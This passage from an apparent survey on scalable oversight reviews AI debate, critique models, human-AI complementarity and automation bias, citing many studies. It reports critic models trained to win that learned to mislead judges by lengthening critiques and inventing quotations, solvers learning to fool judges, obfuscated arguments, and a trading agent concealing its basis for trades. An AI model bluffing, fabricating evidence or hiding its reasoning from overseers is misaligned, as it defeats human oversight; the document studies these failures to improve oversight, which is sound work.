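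In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and its critiques made no difference. The judges in these pairings also verified the solution much less often once they had a critique, and summarised the critique instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but before giving critiques to people, a developer could check that the critic is better than the reader at spotting the fault in question and that the reader tests what the critic reports.

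### How debate narrows a disagreement

A lone critic can exaggerate without anyone contradicting it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, in which two models defend opposing answers. They take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Because one model's gain is the other's loss, training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

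Suppose a long reply tells the student with a work-study award that she may qualify for food benefits. A challenger objects that she works fewer than 20 hours a week, and the defender answers that the work-study exemption does not require 20 hours. The challenger accepts this but argues that her award does not cover the autumn term. The defender then quotes the line of the award letter that gives the dates, so the judge has to read only that line instead of 40 statements.

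The judge also accepts every statement the challenger didn't dispute, such as the date of her application, because a challenger trying to win would have attacked any false statement it could find. But if both models rely on the same false rule, neither will dispute it, and the debate will hide the error just as agreement between two judges does.

Debate can shrink even a very long piece of work quickly. Suppose a model adds up 1,024 payments and another model reports a different total. They compare their subtotals for the first 512 payments. If these differ, the dispute is in the first half, and if they match, it is in the second. Each exchange halves the number of payments in dispute, so after $k$ exchanges

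$$n_k = \frac{1024}{2^k}$$

payments are left. After ten exchanges there is one, and the judge can settle the matter by looking at a single receipt.

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who hears one side can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is far larger. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in certain board games. A full proof would have to cover every possible reply, but if two expert players play the game, the judge only has to see who won. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also describes such a game as a debate about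 who should win.

The judge in the first experiment was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels. But the agents could not give it false pixels, so the experiment could not show whether a person would recognise a lie.

### Is a true claim easier to defend?

Debate depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. This is true in the payments example because a false total must contain a false subtotal, which the honest model can always find. The honest model has less of an advantage in ordinary arguments.

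*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) objects that a model can defend a false claim without lying. A model that sincerely believes the false answer may argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the true one, so the debate may show which model is more persuasive but not which is right.

Another difficulty is obfuscated arguments. A model might present a chain of 1,000 plausible steps, one of them wrong, and neither side may be able to identify which. The honest model may correctly reject the conclusion but be unable to show the judge the faulty step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a related weakness in the original theory, which allowed the honest side computing power that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In its protocols, the honest side needs much less, even if the dishonest side has exponentially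 more. But *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments, along with good human input, among the things debate needs before it could support a case that a very capable system is safe.

The judge's input may be poor even when the final claim is small. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that the beliefs and biases judges bring to a debate can produce systematic errors. A debater trained to win could learn to exploit these errors.

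### Experiments with human judges

In early experiments, people debated multiple-choice questions about short stories, arguing for two of the answers over one or two turns. These debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judges could not read the story but could question the debaters. Debates between skilled people helped these judges, but debates between GPT-4 models did not. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a study by Khan and colleagues in which both human and model judges became more accurate as the AI debaters got stronger.

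In these successful experiments, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, so part of the benefit came from hearing quotations from it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also tested tasks without hidden texts, using models as judges. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A caseworker who already has the whole file may gain less from debate than one who has not seen it.

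Two later studies gave human judges questions on which many of them already held a view. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged whether claims were true, including one that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could ask them questions. In a comparison condition, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time.

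*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, with three turns per side and at most 100 words per turn.

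| Study | What the person received | Right before (%) | Right after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

People improved after debates in both studies and did not improve after hearing one adviser. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate helped sceptics and people with mainstream views by about seven points each. A single adviser harmed people with mainstream views the most. They changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% after a debate. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate had an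 advantage of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

The comparison understates how well a single adviser would do, because a useful model is right more than half the time. About 84% of people's final answers were right when Rahman and colleagues' adviser argued for the truth, and about 37% were right when it argued for a falsehood. If people responded the same way to a more accurate adviser, it would have matched the debates by being right about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful on questions where the model's first answer is unreliable, which are also the questions a well-designed system would escalate.

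Carro and colleagues' judges were less accurate after debate than Rahman's. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. With only about 90 people in the main debate condition, a final accuracy of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The improvement from 41.3% is unlikely to be due to chance, but it mostly shows that debate can undo a false belief. It gives little evidence that one person can decide reliably after a debate.

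Several people together did better than one. A vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time, though letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. More confident people were also right more often. Of everyone who judged a debate, including those who later discussed it, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A system could accept confident human verdicts on small points and ask another person about the rest, but Rahman and colleagues found that people who were more than 80% confident were still overconfident.

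Debate had mixed results with model judges in Carro and colleagues' study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so debate had fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

### Letting the models look for the disputed point together

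Debaters have a reason to keep arguing points they have lost. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead told two models to find the truth together. In each round, the models identify the crux, which is the premise or step that explains why their answers differ. Each model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. If they still disagree after five rounds, the judge decides.

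The experiment used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models had the right answer. The judges were weaker models that scored 19.6% on their own. They were right 62.1% of the time after the joint search, 49.2% after a debate and 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two models. On average, the more accurate model in each pair had been right on 64.6% of the questions, so a judge who knew which model that was would have done slightly better by always trusting it.

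The judges had very little to decide. The models agreed on all but 12 questions, and when they agreed, GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, accepted their answer in all but two cases. Sometimes the model that had been right switched to the other model's wrong answer. A person who saw only the agreed answer would not know that the models had disagreed. A system for human judges should therefore keep the original disagreement, the crux and the reason one model changed its answer. In the student's case, it might note that one model first answered that she was ineligible, then changed its answer after reading the dates on her award letter.

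### Training with a critic

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training, where the judge's decision becomes the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this with a weaker model in place of the human judge. One model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The judge, a smaller model that did not change during training, read each solution and critique eight times and voted each time on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, $r$, and the critic's was $1 - r$.

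Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. It peaked at 77.3% when the reward came from known answers instead of a judge, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and an answer key. Accuracy also stayed close to its peak as training continued with the critic, but fell without it as the solver learned to fool the judge. This stability may matter more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

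In early runs, the critic also learned to mislead the judge, which treated longer critiques as better. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem, although the solver had been right on roughly two-thirds of them when training began. Kenton and colleagues therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The limits kept the contest balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

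Even with a limit, the critic rarely confirmed correct solutions by late in training. It had been instructed to, but its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected one. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more accurate, and the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues had found that replies made no difference, but their critics had not been trained to win.

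No people judged these debates, so the 74.7% does not estimate how well human judges would do. The judge and the solver were related models with similar training, and a person would have different blind spots. The problems also had definite answers, unlike a dispute about whether a policy is fair. Kenton and colleagues note that persuasive but unsound arguments may be harder to recognise in such disputes.

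The experiment still gives designers reason to worry that a critic rewarded for persuading people may learn to bluff. A short critique can contain a made-up quotation as easily as a long one, so a person deciding a disputed point needs to see the source beside the claim, such as the award letter next to the critic's statement about its dates.

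## Does a person's decision make the result more accurate?

Sending disputed points to a person improves accuracy only if the person is right more often than the model on those points. People and models make different mistakes, so a system that always chose correctly between their answers would be far more accurate than either alone. The systems tested so far capture little of that gain. People still do better at some kinds of judgement, but when experts and models have disagreed on hard technical questions, the expert has sometimes been wrong.

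### Opportunity and risk

Complementarity means that people and models together are more accurate than either alone. To measure how much room there is for it, Shi and colleagues had people and models answer the same questions. They define the opportunity, $\Omega$, as the share of questions that people get right and the model gets wrong, and the risk, $R$, as the share that the model gets right and people get wrong. If the model's answer is that the work-study student is ineligible and a caseworker knows about the exemption, the case counts toward the opportunity. If the model answers correctly and the caseworker overrules it because of the 20-hour requirement, the case counts toward the risk.

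Now imagine a perfect chooser, which picks a right answer whenever either source has one. It succeeds if the model is right, and also if the model is wrong and the person is right. These two cases never overlap, so its accuracy is

$$O = \Pr(\text{model right}) + \Omega.$$

If both are right on a share $B$ of the questions, the model's accuracy is $B + R$, the person's is $B + \Omega$, and the perfect chooser's is $B + \Omega + R$. Its gain over the better of the two is therefore

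$$O - \max(B + R,\; B + \Omega) = \min(\Omega, R).$$

If a person and a model get the same questions wrong, neither can correct the other. Even when their mistakes differ, a real system has to guess which one to believe. It gains a right answer each time it sends the person a case that only the person would get right, and loses one each time it sends a case that only the model would get right. The escalation rule given earlier also includes the time and effort of asking.

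### How different the mistakes are

Shi and colleagues collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets on tasks related to AI safety, such as spotting deception by an AI agent, refusing dangerous instructions to a household robot and checking facts. They recruited 416 non-experts through Prolific, a website where people do paid online studies. Three of them answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The results for people working without help and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, were as follows.

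| | Sonnet right (%) | Sonnet wrong (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8 | 12.7 (opportunity) | 62.5 |
| People wrong | 15.5 (risk) | 22.0 | 37.5 |
| Total | 65.3 | 34.7 | 100 |

A perfect chooser would have been right on 78.0% of the questions, nearly 13 points more than Sonnet. People and Sonnet tended to get the same questions wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, the opportunity would have been 21.7% and the perfect chooser would have reached 87.0%.

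The two models, Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had even more errors in common than people and a model did. The correlation was 0.60 between the two models and 0.41 between people and a model. On the questions set aside for testing, a perfect chooser would have scored between 78.1% and 79.1% when choosing between people's answers and one model's, but only 74.9% when choosing between the two models' answers. A second opinion can be useful even when it comes from a less accurate judge. People were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

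These figures come from tasks that Shi and colleagues chose because models do badly on them. They required a screening model to score below 70%, and rejected a test of hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%. The opportunity cannot exceed the model's error rate, so a perfect chooser could have gained at most 4.2 points on that test.

The perfect chooser also gets credit for lucky guesses. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each is right half the time, but at least one is right 75% of the time. The opportunity is then 25 points, and no real chooser could capture any of it. One of the eight datasets, Attune, asks which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. On the test questions, Sonnet was right 53.4% of the time and people 46.1%, both close to chance, so much of Attune's 17-point opportunity may be luck.

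### How much of the opportunity systems captured

Shi and colleagues tested three rules for choosing between the two answers. The first takes the answer from the more confident source, the second asks people whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold, and the third uses both confidence scores to predict how likely each source is to be right. They applied these rules to 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. On average, the result was 0.3 points worse than always using the better single source. Even that figure is too favourable, because for each combination they counted only the rule that did best on the test questions.

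A developer often learns which source is better only afterwards, so might prefer to compare the combined system with the model alone. The table shows that comparison for Sonnet and unassisted people, using the rule that predicts each source's chance of being right. It lists results for six of the eight datasets and the total for all eight.

| Task | Questions | Sonnet (%) | People (%) | Combined (%) | Perfect chooser (%) |
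|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply (Attune) | 412 | 53.4 | 46.1 | 52.4 | 70.4 |
| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 1,227 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 83.7 |
| Facts to look up (FACTS) | 240 | 81.2 | 80.4 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Deception (Liar's Bench) | 371 | 46.6 | 46.9 | 48.0 | 61.5 |
| Robot safety (SafeAgentBench) | 511 | 78.3 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 88.3 |
| Group differences (Diff-Aware) | 58 | 84.5 | 37.9 | 79.3 | 91.4 |
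| All eight datasets | 3,163 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 68.0 | 79.1 |

Combining people with Sonnet gained about one point of the 12 available. The largest gain was on FACTS, where the combination beat either alone by at least five points. But Gemini scored 89.2% on the same questions without human help, so switching models would have improved accuracy more than adding people did.

On robot safety, people were more accurate than Sonnet, but the rule nearly always kept Sonnet's answer. In hindsight, using people for every SafeAgentBench question and Sonnet for everything else would have raised overall accuracy by one point, as much as the rule did.

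Choosing between the model's answer and the person's by confidence failed because Sonnet often had high confidence in wrong answers. On 39 unsafe robot tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so the confidence rule, which takes the answer from the more confident source, never chose the human answer. With Gemini, the prediction rule chose the model every time and missed all 418 corrections people could have made. With Sonnet, the prediction rule sent 83 more questions to people than the confidence rule did, and people corrected 17 errors and introduced 16.

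The researchers also tried having a language model read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it. They based its instructions on patterns from an earlier study, such as people being good at noticing manipulation in a conversation. Assigning questions this way was no better on average than using the AI alone. Neither the content of a question nor the AI's confidence in its answer reliably predicted where people would do better.

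### Help from a model made people less useful as a check

Shi and colleagues also tested whether AI assistance would improve the human answers. In one method, Sonnet gave three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each but without stating its confidence. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could then change.

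People's overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with three candidate answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the three candidates. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions. On questions that the models got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the three candidates and 11.5 points with the smaller questions.

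The help therefore moved people's answers towards the model's, as automation bias would predict. An assisted person can look as accurate as before while correcting far fewer errors. With Sonnet's 34.7% error rate, the opportunity falls from 12.7% to about 7.1%, so someone who always chose correctly between the two answers could reach only 72.4% accuracy instead of 78.0%.

In one question, raters had to decide whether an AI trading agent's report to its manager was deceptive. The agent had bought shares after several insider tips, and the report listed the tips among the information it had used. The three people who worked alone said the report was not deceptive, which was the expected answer. Three others saw Sonnet's candidate answers, including an argument that the agent had tried to hide the real basis for the trade. All three judged the report deceptive, but they reported less confidence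 on average than the first group.

The comparison between assisted and unassisted people is observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. Some also comes from differences in the tools. On FACTS, accuracy fell by 26.3 points when people saw Sonnet's three candidates, but the assistant could not search the web, while the version of Sonnet tested alone could. On Diff-Aware, whose questions draw on legislation and medical sources and concern when groups should receive different treatment, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. A model helps most where people have little knowledge and the model has a lot, but in those cases a person adds little to the model's own answer.

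### Earlier results

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person and to underperform it when that was the AI. Results were also worse for making decisions than for creating content. Most of the experiments used AI systems far weaker than today's, so the average is weak evidence about any current model. The direction of the results still fits Shi and colleagues' findings, since a person who is usually less accurate than the AI has to know when not to overrule it.

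Two more recent studies, on which Shi and colleagues built their own, got different results from combining people's separate answers with an AI's. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study of fact-checking at Google DeepMind, used the AI's confidence to decide how to combine its ratings with people's. The combination was more accurate than either source alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried a wider range of tasks and gained only 0.4 points over AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, so the combination achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain. Fact-checking may suit this approach unusually well, because a person can look up a source that the model missed or misread. It was also the task on which Shi and colleagues' combination gained most.

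Jain and colleagues found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts, but that they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. People's trust was more appropriate when the assistant showed only search results and evidence. For a disputed point about a student's award letter, this would mean showing the caseworker the letter and the rule, but not the model's conclusion.

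### Where ordinary raters did better

The clearest human advantage in Shi and colleagues' data was in recognising physical danger. When instructions to a household robot specified the objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. People also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and accepted only one safe task that Sonnet refused. If an accident is much worse than a needless refusal, the extra caution is worthwhile. However, all the unassisted judgements on this dataset came from only 11 people, so another group might do noticeably better or worse.

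Among reports by trading agents like the one above, people correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, and Sonnet correctly judged two that people called deceptive. But people missed four deceptive reports that Sonnet caught, and caught none that Sonnet missed. A person reviewing the reports Sonnet flagged as deceptive would have prevented many false alarms, but a person who could overrule its findings in either direction would also have let some deception through.

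Some apparent advantages of human decisions don't require human judgement. CulturalBench lists several answers to a question about a culture, and raters mark each one true or false. Among the questions that either people or Sonnet, but not both, got entirely right, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times when Sonnet had marked more than one answer true. When Sonnet had marked exactly one true, it was right 133 times and people 20 times. Only one answer is true in 1,141 of the 1,227 questions, so a program could have spotted most of Sonnet's suspicious responses by counting the answers it marked true.

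The human results also depend on having three people. On CulturalBench, the committee was right 71.0% of the time, while the average individual was right 60.2% of the time. On FACTS, the figures were 80.4% and 71.2%. An organisation that escalates a case to one reviewer should expect accuracy closer to the individual figures, unless the reviewer knows the subject better than Shi and colleagues' raters did.

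### When the expert's answer is in doubt

All these calculations assume that someone knows the right answer. Researchers usually take it from an expert, and a mistake in the answer key changes both sides of the comparison. If the key is wrong and the model is right, the model's answer counts as an error, and if the person makes the same mistake as the key, the question counts as an opportunity. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of a dataset's answers to be accurate, but the 10% error rate this allows would be nearly as large as the 12.7% opportunity they measured.

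Experts who grade mathematical proofs face this difficulty because a proof can be mostly right. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used 1,000 attempted proofs of Olympiad problems that experts had marked from 0 to 7, with 6 as the pass mark. Three inexpensive models, each given a reference solution, graded the same proofs, and a proof passed only if all three passed it. This verdict matched the expert's in 879 cases. Of the other 121, the models passed 45 that the expert had failed and failed 76 that the expert had passed.

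Grayzel then gave 40 of the disputed proofs to a stronger model, GPT-5.5, without showing it anyone's grade. It agreed with the expert on 22 and with the cheaper judges on 18. If most of the disputes had been plain mistakes by the cheaper judges, GPT-5.5 would probably have agreed with the expert much more often. The expert may still have been right on those 18, since GPT-5.5 may share the other models' faults.

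Many of the disputes were more about the marking scheme than the mathematics. The models could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a model that thought a proof was largely right with a gap had to choose between 1 and 6. Of the 45 proofs that the models passed and the expert failed, the expert gave 32 a mark of 4 or 5. In other cases, the verdict depended on whether a student could cite a classical theorem without proving it. Rubric disputes like these are for whoever owns the marking scheme to settle.

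Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to check problems in their own fields that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. In three collections taken from public sources, only four of 152 apparent failures were the model's fault. The others came from flawed questions, wrong reference answers or faulty automatic grading. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same quantity. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection written by experts, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading.

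*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading specialist up to a day. The researchers at first thought GPT-6 Astra had got several of them wrong, so they consulted the physicists who had written those problems, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, Astra's answers to those problems all turned out to be right. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than 3 dollars per problem.

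A system that treated the experts' original solutions as final would have replaced right answers with wrong ones. The disagreement was valuable because it led people to recheck work they had considered finished. A person deciding a technical dispute should therefore be able to change the reference answer as well as the model's.

These rechecks would have missed any mistake that the model shared with the reference answer, just as agreement between two judges can hide a mistake they share. For the three public collections, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, and the experts in Chandra and colleagues' study returned to their solutions where Astra had disagreed.

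### Choosing what is worth doing

Researchers choose a problem long before they reach the calculation, and Chandra and colleagues argue that this choice still needs experts. In their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. They acknowledge that they cannot quantify this and that other researchers' experience may differ.

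In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured a similar ability in AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, then discussed it in pairs and could revise their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each pair.

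The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. For this estimate, they drew a score for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

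Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little. Still, GPT-5.6-Sol had solved most of the corrected physics problems in Ansari and colleagues' study, so judging proposals seems to take a different ability from solving well-defined problems.

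The format of the test may explain part of the gap between models and researchers. Fable 5 agreed with researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, which implies it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models given such pairs focus too much on how closely each proposal answers the question. A developer might therefore get better judgements by changing the prompt.

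The human advantage is also smaller than it looks from the 77% and 60% figures. Before discussion, and without any selection, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion, along with keeping only strongly held preferences, raised agreement to 68%. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and limiting how often a proposal could appear, raised it to 77%. Some of the early disagreement came from misreading, which discussion could correct, and some from real differences over whether a technique would work.

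A single researcher's quick opinion on a close call is therefore weak evidence, even in a field where people do better than models. The selection also favours people, because it keeps the cases researchers feel strongly about and treats their preferences as the right answers. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Learning whose judgement was better would require carrying out both proposals in each pair and comparing the results.

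## Why do people accept a model's errors, and what reduces this?

Raters in a study by Shi and colleagues corrected far fewer of a model's errors once they had seen its suggestions. People accept wrong output partly because checking takes attention and effort, and partly because they have good reason to trust a model that is usually right. They rely on the model less if they have to give their own answer before seeing its answer, and explanations help if they make the model's answer easy to check. Paying people or giving them time to research has done little to help those who lack the knowledge to recognise the error.

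### Three biases and two kinds of error

Automation bias involves neglecting evidence against a machine's output. Complacency means not monitoring the machine closely enough, often because it has worked well so far. Confirmation bias means giving too much weight to evidence for what one already believes, whether or not a machine is involved.

Suppose a caseworker is reviewing a chatbot's answer that wrongly tells the student with a work-study award that she must also work 20 hours a week. If the caseworker has the correct rule in front of her and approves the answer anyway, she shows automation bias. If she has just approved 99 good answers and only glances at this one, she has become complacent. If she has always believed that students cannot get food benefits, and reads the award letter as more evidence of that, she shows confirmation bias. These biases can reinforce one another, because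 someone who trusts the chatbot may notice mainly the evidence that supports it.

Researchers also separate two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the caseworker passes on the 20-hour requirement. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the answer might leave out the condition that the student must expect to work during the term, and the caseworker might not notice. A critique can encourage errors of omission too. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, readers who had a model's list of flaws reported only about half as many flaws of their own.

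*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. Complacency occurs when people's other tasks compete with the machine for their attention. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable and they are multitasking near the end of a shift.

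### How strong the effect is

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields. Most found that decision support improved performance overall, but wrong advice from clinical systems raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If clinicians made mistakes in 20% of cases without advice, they would make them in about 25% with wrong advice. The review proposes counting the cases in which a person abandons a right answer after receiving wrong advice. This separates the harm done by the advice from mistakes that have other causes, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains.

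A study of radiologists found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right (%) | Ratings correct when it was wrong (%) |
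|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions did not come from a working product, so these percentages may not apply to a product used in a hospital.

Language models can produce the same bias in their users. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using a leading LLM showed automation bias in their diagnoses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated, though the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. In one experiment it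 describes, 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

People also reject correct advice from models. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The public followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0% and the cadets at 3.9%, but both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. The cadets' background seems to have protected them from bad advice without making them more willing to take good advice. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious could therefore lead them to accept fewer errors but reject more correct advice.

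### What a self-correction loop may add

A self-correction loop may strengthen automation bias, because its output is polished, has already been critiqued and is usually right. This is an inference from related findings. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to accept errors, but none of the studies it found tested this directly.

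The errors that remain after a loop may also be harder to find. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts contain an error and the loop corrects 16 of them without introducing new ones. The reviewer now has to find, among 100 answers, the four errors that the critic missed. With so few errors left, she has less reason to search. If she knows that a critic has checked the answers, she may also feel that checking is no longer her responsibility.

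The loop may still be worth having, because even if the reviewer catches none of the four remaining errors, the result is as good as if she had caught 80% of the errors in the original drafts. But an organisation may mistakenly count her approval as a second safeguard when it adds almost nothing to the loop's corrections.

### Two studies of people judging a usually reliable model

Recchia and colleagues tested how well people oversee a model that they know to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, they recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so few participants were likely to know the answers. The researchers had already put the same questions to the model directly, and it had answered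 three of each person's four correctly and one incorrectly.

Participants first gave their own answer and a probability that it was right. They then questioned the model, GPT-3.5, for as long as they liked and answered again. Before the conversation, half of them read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but the model's own answers were right 75% of the time.

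The reported results are enough to reconstruct roughly how the 768 final answers divided. The first row depends on the rounded figure of 71%, so it could be off by a few answers.

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 473 | 103 | 576 |
| Model wrong | 72 | 120 | 192 |

People corrected 72 of the model's 192 errors but gave wrong answers to about 103 questions that it had answered correctly, so they were right only about 41% of the time when they disagreed with it. Some of the corrections owed little to their judgement. In 20 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one earlier. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in its answers or worked out the right answer by questioning it in several ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not expose a model that was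 consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

People who had read arguments for both answers scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They were clearly more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Overall, though, the people who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities, probably because the others were more confident in a model that was right three times out of four.

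The second study gave people more time and access to other sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

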